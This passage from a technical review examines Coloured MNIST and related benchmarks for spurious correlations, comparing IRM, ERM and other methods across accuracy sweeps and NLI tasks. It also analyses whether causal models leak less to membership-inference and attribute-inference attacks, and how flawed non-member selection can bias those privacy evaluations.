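| V-REx | 71.5 | 71.1 | 68.6 | 0.04 |
| Meta-IRM | 70.9 | 70.8 | 70.4 | 0.01 |
| Greyscale oracle | 72.6 | 72.7 | 73.0 | 0.00 |
| IRMv1, half the data | 73.2 | 71.7 | 58.5 | 0.18 |
| Meta-IRM, half the data | 70.6 | 70.5 | 68.3 | 0.03 |

The slope of IRMv1's line gives a q of 0.06, half the estimate from its reversed score alone. The line's height implies that the model misread about 9% of the digits. Meta-IRM's curve is almost flat, so colour explains little of its remaining 2.6-point gap to the oracle.

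Halving the training data made IRMv1 better at the training flip rates of 0.1 and 0.2 but more than eight points worse at 0.9. Someone who tested only at the training rates would have preferred the model that did worse at 0.9. Testing under a mild shift can also mislead. At a flip rate of 0.3, the lines for ERM and IRMv1 both pass through about 70%, so a test there would show no difference between them.

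A model that always gives the same answer scores 50% at every flip rate, so a flat accuracy line doesn't by itself show that a model has learned to classify the digits. Meta-IRM had a nearly flat line close to 50% when Bae and colleagues added a second cue, a small patch in one corner of the image. In the first training environment the colour flip rate was 0.1 and the patch flip rate was 0.2, and in the second these were reversed. When both rates were set to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 in the test, meta-IRM scored 58.1%, 56.8% and 54.5%, while IRMv1 scored 93.5%, 86.4% and 13.4%.

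IRMv1's poor result is partly due to the training environments. A rule that follows colour and patch when they agree and shape when they disagree is equally reliable in both environments, because the two flip rates swap places, so it satisfies IRM's condition. This rule would score 94.5%, 88.0% and 14.5% in the three tests, within two points of IRMv1's scores. A low score can mean that the training environments gave no evidence that the cue was unreliable.

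*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) added a fourth environment to the usual three. When the colour correlation in the added environment had the usual direction, accuracy in the reversed environment stayed far below the median. When the added correlation was also reversed, that gap was much smaller. Good results across a sweep therefore mean less if the training data already contained both directions.

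The straight line also assumes that the model does not change during testing. *Beyond Invariance* (2022) describes a method that estimates the mix of labels and colours in a test set from 64 or 512 unlabelled images, then adjusts its predictions. The paper reports results at 21 test correlations, from fully positive to fully negative. ERM got steadily worse as the test correlation moved away from the training setting. The adaptive method's curve was U-shaped: it matched an invariant model in the middle, where colour carries no information, and did better at both ends. In a single reversed test, such a method could beat the shape ceiling even if no test labels had leaked.

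Sweeps are also possible on real text. Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, studied "provenance shift", where the link between a text's source and its label changes. A model trained on clinical notes from two hospitals, for example, may learn each hospital's habits of phrasing and its rate of drug abuse. The toolkit resamples real data to set the strength of the link, which it measures as

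log α = log [P(Y = 1 | Z = 1) / P(Y = 1 | Z = 0)],

where Y is the label and Z the source. The experiments trained at a log α of −0.6, which means that 20% of the texts from one source and 80% from the other had the positive label. In Coloured MNIST's terms this is a flip rate of 0.2. The tests ran from −1 to 1, or from about 0.09 to 0.91.

On three datasets, the worst-group accuracy of models trained by ERM fell almost linearly with log α, which explained 86%, 94% and 97% of its variation. Worst-group accuracy under training conditions did not predict accuracy after the shift well, but this finding comes from five random seeds per dataset, whose scores under training conditions may have been too similar to predict much. Tan and colleagues recommend running a sweep before deployment, fitting a line and monitoring α in the incoming data to estimate current accuracy. Their experiments cover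 only two sources and two labels, in equal proportions, and one direction of training correlation.

### From artificial cues to natural ones

A method that ignores colour on digits can still rely on subtler cues. In *IRM—when it works and when it doesn't*, Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021) tested this in steps using natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis).

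The first step was a language version of Coloured MNIST in which the premise and hypothesis were single letters. A quarter of the training labels were presumably wrong, since a model using these letters correctly was right about 75% of the time. An extra letter matched the label in 80% of cases in one training environment and 90% in the other. In the test, the extra letter was always misleading and the labels were correct. The second step used SNLI, a large collection of real sentence pairs, and BERT, a pretrained language model. An artificial token at the start of the hypothesis indicated the label in 70% and 90% of cases.

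The third step used biases already present in the data. In SNLI, the hypothesis alone often reveals the label, for instance because contradictions tend to contain negations. In MNLI, a similar collection, sentence pairs that share many words tend to be labelled "entailment". Dranker and colleagues trained a deliberately limited model on each bias and sorted the examples by whether the model predicted the label correctly. They then mixed the sorted examples so that the bias predicted the correct label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. The table gives accuracy in per cent, or an F1 score for word overlap, on test examples where the cue is misleading.

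| Task and cue | ERM | IRM | IRM's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial task, artificial cue | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Real sentences, artificial cue | 79.2 | 83.5 | 4.3 |
| Real sentences, hypothesis alone | 62.6 | 65.1 | 2.5 |
| Real sentences, word overlap | 62.7 | 64.1 | 1.5 |

IRM's gains on natural cues are about as large as the variation between its runs, which had standard deviations of 2.3 and 3.9 points. IRM was also 1.8 points less accurate than ERM on examples without the hypothesis bias.

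Much of the drop from 100 points to 4 occurred because the core feature was stronger than the cue, as on a Coloured MNIST with little label noise. A BERT model trained without the token reached about 90% accuracy, while the token indicated the correct label only 80% of the time on average, so ERM did not strongly favour relying on the token. On the natural biases, human annotators also agreed less about the misleading examples, which probably lowers the best achievable score.

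IRM tended to beat ERM when the cue was common and strong and the training set was large. With less data, some IRM runs collapsed to near-chance accuracy. Dranker and colleagues also tested on two challenge sets, HANS and RevisedPremises, that they had not built from their own environments. IRM did worse than ERM on HANS and no better on RevisedPremises, so its gains against one form of a bias did not carry over to another.

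Training on a wide variety of cues may transfer better. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the vision-language models Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B with varying shares of questions that contained misleading cues. Larger shares raised accuracy on questions with types of cue not used in training, but lowered it on ordinary questions. They suspect the models learned new shortcuts for handling questions with misleading cues.

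### When higher accuracy here means higher accuracy there

On many benchmarks, models that are more accurate on the training distribution are also more accurate after the shift, a pattern called "accuracy on the line". In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025), Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues argue that this pattern reveals a fault in the benchmarks, although it has encouraged the view that spurious correlations rarely matter in practice. If using every correlation in the training data still helps after the shift, the shift has not made the spurious ones harmful. They derive conditions under which a shift exposes reliance on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold.

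On Coloured MNIST, models that classify digit shapes perfectly can still differ in q, the fraction of their predictions that follow colour instead of shape. Such models score 75 + 10q percent on held-out training data and 75 − 65q percent on the reversed test, so each point gained on the first comes with a loss of 6.5 points on the second. If models differ only in how well they classify digit shapes, both scores rise together. Whether a study finds that the two scores rise together or move in opposite directions therefore depends partly on the models it compares.

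Salaudeen and colleagues audited leading datasets and found that most showed accuracy on the line. According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), the datasets came from DomainBed and WILDS, a collection of benchmarks based on real-world shifts. The same account gives chest X-rays as an example of where assuming this pattern would be dangerous. Many images of collapsed lungs show a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, so a model that relies on the tube will miss untreated patients.

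*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that averaging over very different test examples can make models with higher in-distribution accuracy appear to have higher out-of-distribution accuracy too. A spurious correlation can therefore hurt accuracy on part of a benchmark even when the benchmark looks harmless as a whole.

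If DomainBed's photographs contain no harmful spurious correlation, ERM's strong results on them don't show whether methods for removing such correlations work. A benchmark chosen because its shift is harmful can't be used to estimate how often such shifts occur. A hospital with X-rays from ten sites therefore still has to find out which kind of shift it faces.

### Do the rankings carry over?

Medina and colleagues provide one of the few direct comparisons, because they used the same type of network throughout. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

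| Method | Coloured MNIST | Waterbirds | Spawrious, easy one-to-one | Spawrious, hard many-to-many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 25.1 | 23.7 | 84.1 | 54.9 |
| IRM | 64.6 | 84.4 | 86.2 | 35.2 |
| MMD | 62.0 | 85.6 | 86.2 | 54.4 |
| CORAL | 59.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 | 53.7 |
| DANN | 66.4 | 85.4 | 87.6 | 55.4 |
| CDANN | 21.0 | 84.7 | 85.2 | 48.2 |
| Group DRO | 63.8 | 86.0 | 90.3 | 54.4 |

MMD, DANN and CDANN, like CORAL, try to make the learned features similar across environments. IRM came second on Coloured MNIST, second to last on Waterbirds and last on hard Spawrious. CDANN was worse than ERM on Coloured MNIST but 61 points better on Waterbirds. The rank correlations between Coloured MNIST and the other three columns are about 0.3, 0.7 and 0.25, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With only seven methods, none of these values is clearly different from zero. The order on Waterbirds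 is also mostly noise, since the six methods other than ERM scored within two points of each other.

Results also differ between photographic benchmarks. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, 2026) reports that LISA, a method that blends training examples, beat ERM by 18 points on Waterbirds but was 1.5 points behind on MetaShift, a set of photos of cats and dogs in different surroundings. ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 70.8% in that paper, compared with 23.7% in the version that Medina and colleagues used, so the size of a method's gain depends heavily on the baseline.

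On the three text datasets from Tan and colleagues, worst-group accuracy after the shift averaged 57% for ERM and 59% for IRM. Balancing the training data gave higher averages, 64% when they repeated rare examples and 65% when they discarded common ones.

### A necessary test or a tailored one

The best argument for Coloured MNIST is that it is a minimum requirement. The cue is obvious, the environments differ in the right way, there is plenty of data, and success and failure are up to 65 points apart. If a method that works by comparing environments can't find the digit's shape here, there is little reason to trust it with hospital records. Many authors seem to use the dataset this way, as one test among several. For example, *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) tests on a version of it alongside Waterbirds, CelebA and MetaShift. Parast,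 Islam and colleagues (2026), however, use joined digits and photographs as their synthetic test in *HSFM*.

But the requirement applies only to methods whose assumptions the dataset meets. A method for covariate shift may fail on Coloured MNIST and still be useful for photographs. CDANN's results on Waterbirds are a reason not to discard a method after one bad score, especially as CDANN's Coloured MNIST scores varied greatly between runs.

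The objection to Coloured MNIST is that researchers can design a method around its peculiarities. *OoD Bench* (2022) observes that new methods tend to be reported as the best on only one kind of benchmark. Coloured MNIST has a single spurious cue with two values, and a penalty that works on it can be useless against cues spread over many features. A method can also outperform others for reasons unrelated to its main idea. Medina and colleagues proposed eX2L, which penalises a classifier for relying on the same parts of an image as a second network trained to recognise the spurious feature. In a screening run on Coloured MNIST, one version had a worst-group validation accuracy of 5% with ordinary random sampling and 66% when every combination of label and colour appeared equally often. Most of its advantage over ERM therefore seems to depend on the sampling, which requires colour labels that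 ERM and IRM did not get. The comparison does not include ERM with the same balanced sampling, which would be the natural control.

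## Testing whether causal models reveal less about their training data

Someone whose medical record helped to train an HIV-detection model might not want others to find that out. In *Alleviating Privacy Attacks via Causal Learning*, Tople, Sharma and Nori (2020) argue that a model reveals less about its training examples if it relies only on the causes of the label. If so, a training method that avoids shortcuts would also protect privacy. Their experiment on Coloured MNIST seems to support this, but the examples from outside the training set had the opposite colour pattern to those inside it, which alone can explain the result.

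### Membership inference and differential privacy

Membership inference means guessing from a model's outputs whether a given example was in its training data. Training examples are called members and all other examples non-members. Models tend to have a lower loss on members, so a simple attack picks a threshold and guesses "member" whenever the loss is below it. Attack accuracy is the share of correct guesses on an equal mix of members and non-members, so random guessing scores 50%. Membership advantage rescales this figure so that random guessing scores 0 and a perfect attack scores 1:

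advantage = P(guess "member" | member) − P(guess "member" | non-member) = 2 × attack accuracy − 1.

An even simpler attack guesses "member" whenever the model's prediction is correct. If the model is right on a share a of members and a share b of non-members, the attack accuracy is

(a + 1 − b) / 2 = 1/2 + (a − b)/2.

A model that classifies 100% of members and 80% of non-members correctly therefore gives this attack an accuracy of 60%.

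Differential privacy is a guarantee about the training procedure, whatever attack someone later tries. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example and any set S of possible results,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

A smaller ε means a single example has less influence on the result, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. Some definitions compare datasets that differ by adding or removing one example, and others compare datasets that differ by replacing one. Procedures usually meet the condition by adding random noise. The amount of noise required depends on the procedure's sensitivity, which is the most that changing one example can change the result before noise is added. With Laplace noise, a common choice, the scale must be the sensitivity divided by ε, so halving the sensitivity halves ε for the same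 noise.

This guarantee limits every membership attack. If a coin flip decides whether an example joins the training set, and δ is zero, attack accuracy cannot exceed e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 73% for ε = 1 and 99.3% for ε = 5. The limit applies only if the same example could have been either a member or a non-member. It does not restrict how well an attacker can tell members from non-members when the two groups are coloured differently.

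### The argument for causal models

Tople and colleagues compare causal models, which use only the direct causes of the label, with associational models, which can use anything that correlates with it. They assume, as is usual, that the relation between the label and its causes is the same in every distribution, so only the best associational predictor can change. Their bound on the error in a new distribution therefore has an extra term for associational models, which measures how much the best predictors for the old and new distributions disagree. This disagreement is large on Coloured MNIST.

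Sensitivity measures how much a trained model can change when one example in its training data changes. If the new example comes from a different distribution, it may contradict a correlation that an associational model relies on, as a cow on a beach would. It is less likely to contradict a causal relation, because that relation also holds in the new distribution. Tople and colleagues show that, with enough training data and under some conditions on the loss function, a causal model's sensitivity is no greater than an associational model's. The same amount of noise therefore gives the causal model an equal or smaller ε.

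A smaller ε lowers the limit on attack accuracy. A causal model's losses on members and non-members should also be more alike, which leaves a loss-based attack less to work with. Tople and colleagues conclude that the greatest possible membership advantage against a causal model is no higher than against an associational one. With unlimited training data, attacks on a causal model should do no better than chance, even if the non-members come from another distribution. (This also requires the label to be equally predictable in both distributions. If sevens had noisier labels than ones, a causal model's loss would rise on a test set with more sevens.)

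The most demanding assumption is that the model's builder has observed every causal feature and knows which features are causal. The theorems also compare worst cases, so they do not imply that a given causal network leaks less than a given associational one.

Tople and colleagues first tested the claim on data from Bayesian networks, which specify how each variable's probabilities depend on its direct causes, so the causes are known exactly, as the theorems require. Attacks on ordinary neural networks were up to 80% accurate, while attacks on causal models stayed near 50%. Attacks were more accurate when the non-members came from a different distribution.

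Coloured MNIST gives the model pixels instead of a list of causal features, so Tople and colleagues used IRM as the causal method and ERM as the associational one. The figures are in per cent.

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87 | 16 | 66 |
| IRM | 70 | 69 | 53 |

The theorems do not strictly cover this experiment, because nothing guarantees that IRM finds the core feature.

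### Detecting membership or detecting colour

The non-members in this experiment came from the test environment, where the colour correlation is reversed. An attacker can exploit this without using any model by guessing "member" whenever the colour matches the label and "non-member" otherwise. This rule is right for 85% of the members and 90% of the non-members, whose colour usually conflicts with the label, so its overall accuracy is 87.5%.

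The correct-prediction attack gets much of the same information from the model. It scores (87 + 84)/2 = 85.5% against ERM and (70 + 31)/2 = 50.5% against IRM, figures that follow directly from the accuracies in the table. The difference is large because ERM relies on colour, as the test accuracy had already shown.

The attacker in the original experiment did worse than this against ERM, at 66%, because it saw only the model's output confidences and not the labels. But ERM's confidence is higher when shape and colour agree, so it still reveals the colour pattern. Shape and colour agree in 67.5% of training images and conflict in 70% of test images. An attacker who guesses "member" when confidence is high is therefore right (67.5 + 70)/2 = 68.75% of the time, slightly more than the reported 66%. ERM could have produced this result without memorising any images. IRM mostly ignores colour, so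 its confidence depends little on whether shape and colour agree, and one would expect an attack accuracy near 50%.

A simple check is to run the attack on two sets of images that the model has never seen, one with the training colours and one with reversed colours. In the sweep by Bae and colleagues, ERM was about 84% accurate on fresh images with the training flip rates. If it is 16% accurate on reversed images, the correct-prediction attack separates the two sets with an accuracy of (84 + 84)/2 = 84%, although neither contains a member. When the non-members have the training colours, the same attack is about 51.5% accurate, because ERM is 87% accurate on members and 84% accurate on non-members.

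Memorisation and reliance on colour are separate properties, and their effects on the accuracy of the correct-prediction attack depend on which of the two kinds of non-members is used. The table gives the attack's percentage accuracy against four idealised models. The memorising models fit every training label but follow their rule on new images.

| Model | Non-members with training colours | Non-members with reversed colours |
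|---|---|---|
| Shape rule, no memorisation | 50 | 50 |
| Colour rule, no memorisation | 50 | 87.5 |
| Shape rule, all training labels memorised | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| Colour rule, all training labels memorised | 57.5 | 95 |

A model that follows colour appears to leak a lot of information when tested with reversed non-members, even if it has memorised nothing. When the non-members are matched, the memorising shape model leaks more than the memorising colour model. It has more labels to memorise, because shape conflicts with 25% of the training labels and colour with only 15%. Using only the core feature therefore does not prevent a network from revealing its training data. The theorems concern worst cases and large training sets, so this result doesn't contradict them, but it means the published experiment cannot confirm them.

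A privacy test should measure what the model adds to an attacker's knowledge. An attacker who can already see an image and its label learns nothing new from a model that repeats the pattern between colour and label. This is true even if a real attacker could also exploit a shift, for example when one hospital's model is used on another hospital's patients.

### Choosing non-members from the training distribution

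Research on large models has run into the same problem. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) examined eight published datasets for testing membership inference on models trained on web data. Its "blind" attacks, which never query the model, beat the best reported attack on all eight. In WikiMIA, for example, the members are Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and the non-members are pages about events from 2023 onwards. A blind classifier based only on which words appeared found 94.7% of the members while wrongly flagging 5% of the non-members. The best reported attack found 43.2% at the same error rate.

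*FiMMIA* (2025) uses a blind classifier as a routine check on a benchmark and scores it by AUC, the probability that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member. The AUC should be about 50% if both groups come from the same distribution, but most of the recent benchmarks tested showed severe shifts. The image dataset LAION-MI was mostly unaffected, but Das and colleagues still identified 8.9% of its members while wrongly flagging 1% of non-members. The best reported attack identified 2.5% at the same error rate. Because AUC averages over all examples, it can miss a small group of unusual ones.

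*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) argues that nobody can evaluate a membership attack properly without being able to sample non-members from the right distribution. This is often impossible for a model trained on web data. For Coloured MNIST it only requires running the same code on more digits:

1. Add the label noise and colours to a pool of images before choosing the training set, using a flip rate of 0.2 for half of the pool and 0.1 for the other half.
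2. Within each half, flip a coin for each image to decide whether to train on it or hold it back.
3. Train the model. Fit the attack on some of the members and held-back images, and measure its accuracy on the rest.
4. Train a blind classifier to separate the two groups using only the images and labels. It should score about 50%.
5. Run the attack on held-back images and reversed-colour images as well, and report the result as detection of the colour shift.

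The number of images matters because the real effect may be small. With 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members, the standard error of attack accuracy near 50% is about 0.35 percentage points, so an excess of 1.5 points would be clear. With 200 of each, the standard error is 2.5 points, and the same excess could not be distinguished from chance.

### Membership as a causal question

Even, Berenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks*, define memorisation as the causal effect of including an example in the training set. The treatment is inclusion, and the outcome is the score that the attack gives the example. They distinguish three kinds of evaluation:

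- **Multi-run.** The evaluator trains many models, with a coin flip each time to decide whether to include a given example. This is a randomised trial.
- **One-run.** The evaluator trains one model after flipping a coin for each of many examples, as in the procedure above. Membership is still random, but the examples now affect one another's scores, because they all influence the same model. Even and colleagues show that the estimate remains reliable if the training procedure is stable enough, meaning that changing one example has little effect on the losses on others.
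- **Zero-run.** The evaluator takes a finished model and collects known members and non-members. Membership may now go along with other differences, as in an observational study. The original Coloured MNIST attack has this problem.

Even and colleagues correct a zero-run evaluation by reweighting the non-members to resemble the members. A classifier estimates π(x), the probability that an example like x is a member. Each non-member x then gets a weight proportional to

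π(x) / (1 − π(x)).

On Coloured MNIST the weights can be calculated exactly. Colour matches the label in 85% of members and 10% of reversed non-members, so a non-member gets a weight of 0.85/0.10 = 8.5 if its colour matches and 0.15/0.90, or about 0.17, if it conflicts. Weighting gives the reversed images the same colour-label correlation as the training images. But most of the weight falls on a tenth of the reversed images, so 10,000 of them are only as informative as about 1,400 images drawn with that correlation.

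The method requires overlap, meaning that every kind of example found among the members must also occur among the non-members. Coloured MNIST meets this condition because its correlation is never perfect. If colour always matched the label in the training data and never did in the test data, no weighting could make the two groups comparable.

Even and colleagues tested the correction on CIFAR-10 with a similar design. The members were 90% clean images and 10% noisy ones, and the proportions were reversed for non-members. Reweighting lowered the AUC from about 0.72 to 0.63, close to the 0.65 they obtained with non-members from the same mixture as the members. In a second test, they fine-tuned a small language model on titles of White House press statements from the Biden administration. With Trump-era titles as non-members, the uncorrected AUC was above 0.95. The corrected estimate was close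 to the AUC of about 0.6 they obtained with held-back Biden-era titles.

They also attacked a model trained with differential privacy. The attack appeared to exceed the limit set by the privacy guarantee in the uncorrected evaluation, but stayed within it in the corrected one. An attack that seems to break a valid guarantee is therefore a reason to inspect the non-members.

Comparing members with matched non-members still doesn't show why one method leaks less than another. In *Membership Inference Attacks and Generalization*, Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2022) studied six attacks and tested nine common explanations for their success under two loss functions. They refuted seven of the 18 resulting hypotheses. For one attack, average accuracy was 47 points higher at the largest gap between training and test accuracy than at the smallest. After they controlled for model size, which affects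 both the gap and the attack, the estimated effect of the gap fell to about 30 points.

IRM also differs from ERM in that it can resist memorising false labels, apart from any difference in how the two use colour. The greyscale oracle would be a useful third model because it can use only shape but has no IRM penalty. If the oracle leaked as much as ERM trained on coloured images, IRM's advantage would probably come from its penalty and not from using the core feature.

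### Rotated digits, clothing, X-rays and slabs

In *The Connection between Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Privacy of ML Models*, Mahajan, Tople and Sharma (2021) asked whether models with higher out-of-distribution accuracy leak less about their training data. They used Rotated MNIST and a rotated version of Fashion-MNIST, training on angles from 15 to 75 degrees and testing on 0 and 90 degrees. Each angle had 2,000 images.

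The experiments compared ERM and IRM with four other methods. CSD separates the classifier weights that all environments share from those specific to each. The other three train the model to give similar representations to paired images from different environments. Random-Match pairs random images of the same class, MatchDG learns which images to pair, and Perfect-Match is given the pairs that show the same object at different angles. This information is rarely available in practice, so Perfect-Match serves as an idealised reference.

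The paper calls core features "stable features" and uses mean rank to measure how well a model has learned them. For each image, the evaluator sorts other images by their distance from it in the model's representation and records the rank of the same object at another angle. A low mean rank means rotation hardly changes the representation.

Perfect-Match had the highest out-of-distribution accuracy, the lowest attack accuracy and the lowest mean rank. But Random-Match was more accurate than IRM at the new angles and easier to attack. Across both datasets, attack accuracy followed mean rank more closely than it followed out-of-distribution accuracy.

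Mahajan and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the difference between accuracy and loss. Accuracy depends only on which side of the decision threshold a prediction falls, whereas the attack uses the size of the loss. Suppose two models both give the correct label a probability of 0.9 (a loss of 0.11) on every member. The attacker guesses "member" when the loss is below 0.2. Model A also gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on 70% of non-members, and misclassifies the rest. Model B classifies 90% of non-members correctly, but with a probability of only 0.6 (a loss of 0.51). The attack scores 65% against A and 100% against B, although B is more accurate on non-members.

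Mahajan and colleagues also used the slab dataset, a numerical dataset adapted from Shah and colleagues, which let them measure reliance on core features exactly. One of its two inputs, the linear feature, is spurious but predicts the label by a simple threshold. The other, the slab feature, is the core feature and predicts the label by a more complicated, piecewise linear rule. The slab feature has 10% noise in every environment. The linear feature has 0% and 10% noise in the two training environments, and 20% or 90% at test time.

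Models that kept a high AUC when the linear feature was replaced with random values, and so relied more on the slab feature, were harder to attack at both noise levels. Out-of-distribution accuracy was a less informative measure of reliance. At 20% noise, ERM was more accurate than an oracle trained without the spurious linear feature, even though ERM relied on that feature.

The chest X-rays came from three collections, NIH, CheXpert and RSNA. Each model learned to detect pneumonia from two collections and was tested on the third. Mahajan and colleagues added a spurious cue to the training data by shifting the images of patients without pneumonia downwards. The test images did not have this cue. When the test collection was RSNA or NIH, models with a larger gap between training and test accuracy were also easier to attack. When it was CheXpert, CSD had a larger gap than MatchDG but a similar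 attack accuracy. The researchers could not reliably measure core features in these images, so the experiment cannot show whether those features explain the difference.

### The same problem with new domains

All of these attacks used members from the training domains and non-members from the test domains, so they have the same flaw as the Coloured MNIST experiment. On the slab data, if noise makes the linear feature point to the wrong label, an attacker without access to the model could guess "member" whenever that feature matches the label. This guess would be right 57.5% of the time with 20% test noise and 92.5% of the time with 90%. On the rotated images, a classifier that recognises the angle could also distinguish members from non-members without the model. Reweighting cannot fix the rotated-image experiments, because no non-member has an angle between 15 and 75 degrees and so the angles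 of members and non-members do not overlap.

The paper's own results show that model outputs reveal the domain. In a separate experiment, a small network was used to identify the source of an X-ray from the model's predicted probabilities alone. It was right 61.8% of the time for ERM and 57.1% for a practical method related to Perfect-Match, compared with 33.3% for guessing. On Rotated MNIST, it identified the angle 27.6% of the time for ERM and 16.6% for Perfect-Match, compared with 14.3% for guessing. A membership attack that compares different X-ray sources or rotation angles can use this information.

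The close relation between mean rank and attack accuracy is therefore less surprising than it seems. Mean rank measures whether rotation changes the model's representation, and the attack measures whether the model's losses change at new angles. A model that responds the same way to all angles will do well on both, regardless of what it has memorised. Mahajan and colleagues explain their result similarly, saying that the losses of a model based on core features should change little when the inputs shift.

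They also propose using attack accuracy to measure how well a model has learned core features, and considering it alongside out-of-distribution accuracy when choosing between models. The attack doesn't have to detect membership for this purpose, and the slab results at 20% noise suggest that it can reveal reliance on a shortcut when accuracy does not. But a loss-based attack needs labelled examples from the test domain, so choosing models this way is a form of test-domain selection and needs the same precautions.

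Mahajan and colleagues trained ERM and Perfect-Match with differential privacy, adding noise at values of ε from 1 to 10. On the digits, Perfect-Match was about as hard to attack without noise as it was with ε = 5 or 10, while ERM was much easier to attack without noise than with it. These comparisons again used non-members at new angles, and differential privacy does not guarantee that the difference between angles is hidden. An ε of 5 or 10 also guarantees little, since the limit it places on attack accuracy is above 99%.

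The accuracy results do not depend on the choice of non-members. At equal ε, Perfect-Match was consistently more accurate than ERM, and clearly so on clothing images at the larger values of ε. This supports the idea that learning core features reduces the accuracy lost to private training, but Perfect-Match also used information about which images show the same object. The same object can also appear at up to five training angles. If the privacy guarantee covers one image at a time, an ε of 1 per image gives an ε of 5 for an object with five images.

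### Inferring colour as a sensitive attribute

In attribute inference, an attacker guesses a property of an example, such as a patient's sex, instead of whether the example was in the training set. Mahajan and colleagues coloured 70% of the Rotated MNIST images at random and had an attacker guess from a model's predicted probabilities whether an image was coloured. The particular colour was correlated with the digit in training, although they describe colour as unrelated to the task. They therefore added a test in which each coloured image received a different colour at random. The figures are in per cent.

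| Method | Accuracy at new angles | Accuracy with colours changed | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 95.2 | 25.3 | 97.7 |
| IRM | 95.4 | 25.4 | 97.9 |
| MatchDG | 95.5 | 25.5 | 95.3 |
| CSD | 96.6 | 42.9 | 92.4 |
| Random-Match | 96.8 | 28.9 | 83.0 |
| Perfect-Match | 95.7 | 93.4 | 69.9 |

The methods have almost the same accuracy at new angles, because the link between colour and digit still holds there. They differ more when the colours are changed. A model that always follows colour when it is present would then score about 29%, because it would be right only on images without colour, which make up 30% of the total. Four of the methods score close to this.

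Chance alone decided which images were coloured, so this experiment avoids the shifted-non-member problem. However, Mahajan and colleagues take 50% as the score for guessing, although an attacker who always says "coloured" is right about 70% of the time. Perfect-Match's 69.9% means that the attack learned nothing useful from its outputs. ERM's 97.7% is 28 points above the 70% baseline, compared with 48 points above 50%.

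The attack shows what a model's outputs reveal about its current input, which does not have to be a training example. This matters when a user sends a processed version of an image instead of the image itself, to keep some of its properties private.

Francis, Tenison and Rish (2021), in *Towards Causal Federated Learning For Enhanced Robustness and Privacy*, studied a related attack on training data. In federated learning, several parties train a shared model without pooling their data, and an attacker can examine the updates each party sends. The attacker tried to infer which domain a party's data came from and had less success with causal models. They suggest that causal models leave out features such as colour, so the updates contain less information about those features.

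### Private data with spurious features

Differential privacy makes the choice of features more important, because every statistic a procedure measures uses up part of the privacy budget, the total ε allowed. Asiaee, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, studied this for synthetic data, which an organisation such as a hospital can release in place of real records. Their method uses most of the budget on the features that matter for one prediction task.

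Asiaee and colleagues tested it on artificial records with two causes of the label, ten spurious features that were effects of the label, and ten irrelevant features. Each spurious feature disagreed with the label 10% of the time in training and 50% of the time in the test, so it no longer helped predict the label, but its correlation with the label did not reverse. They trained a simple classifier on the synthetic records and tested it on real ones from the shifted distribution. The table gives the classifier's AUC at ε = 1. In the "causes shift" column, the mix of causes changed instead and the spurious features stayed reliable.

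| Features favoured in the synthetic data | Spurious features break | Causes shift |
|---|---|---|
| Causes only | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Causes and effects | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| Most correlated with the label | 0.49 | 0.94 |

When the spurious features stopped predicting the label, only the method that favoured the causal features did much better than guessing. Leaving the spurious features out hurt accuracy when they remained reliable, because ten features that each match the label 85% of the time together identify it almost perfectly. The right choice of method therefore depends on which shift the user expects, with or without differential privacy.

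These results measure only how useful the private data is. Asiaee and colleagues didn't run a membership attack to test how much it leaks, and PRISM gave the same formal privacy guarantee whichever features it favoured. Dividing the privacy budget optimally or evenly among the causes made almost no difference, so the gain came from choosing the right features rather than from reducing the noise. As in the theorems by Tople and colleagues, someone has to know the causes in advance. If nobody does, PRISM has to select features from the private records, which uses 10% of the budget by default, and it may pick spurious ones.

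## Auditing rare and minority examples

Attack accuracy is an average over a dataset, so it can hide complete exposure of a few examples. Suppose 3 of 60,000 training images carry an unusual mark, and an attacker can tell with certainty that those three were used for training but has to guess on all the others. The attack accuracy is then 50.001% on an equal mix of members and non-members, which looks like perfect privacy. In a dataset with a spurious correlation, the examples most at risk are often this rare. They may carry an uncommon pattern or belong to a small minority that breaks a common one.

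### Patterns planted in a few images

Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, tested how few images a network needs to learn a spurious pattern. They used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. In each, they chose a target class, such as the zeros, and added a fixed pattern to between one and several thousand of its training images. They tried seven patterns:

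- three small marks of increasing strength
- three patterns of random noise over the whole image, with pixel values of up to 0.25, 0.5 or 1
- one pattern that resembles the core feature of another class, so that a zero also has the stroke of a one.

They measured the result with a spurious score. If f_c(x) is the probability that the network gives to the target class c, the score is the share of test images x for which

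f_c(x + pattern) − f_c(x) > ε,

where ε is 1 divided by the number of classes, or 0.1 on these datasets. A strong pattern can also disturb a network that has never seen it, so the score has to be compared with that of a network trained without planted images.

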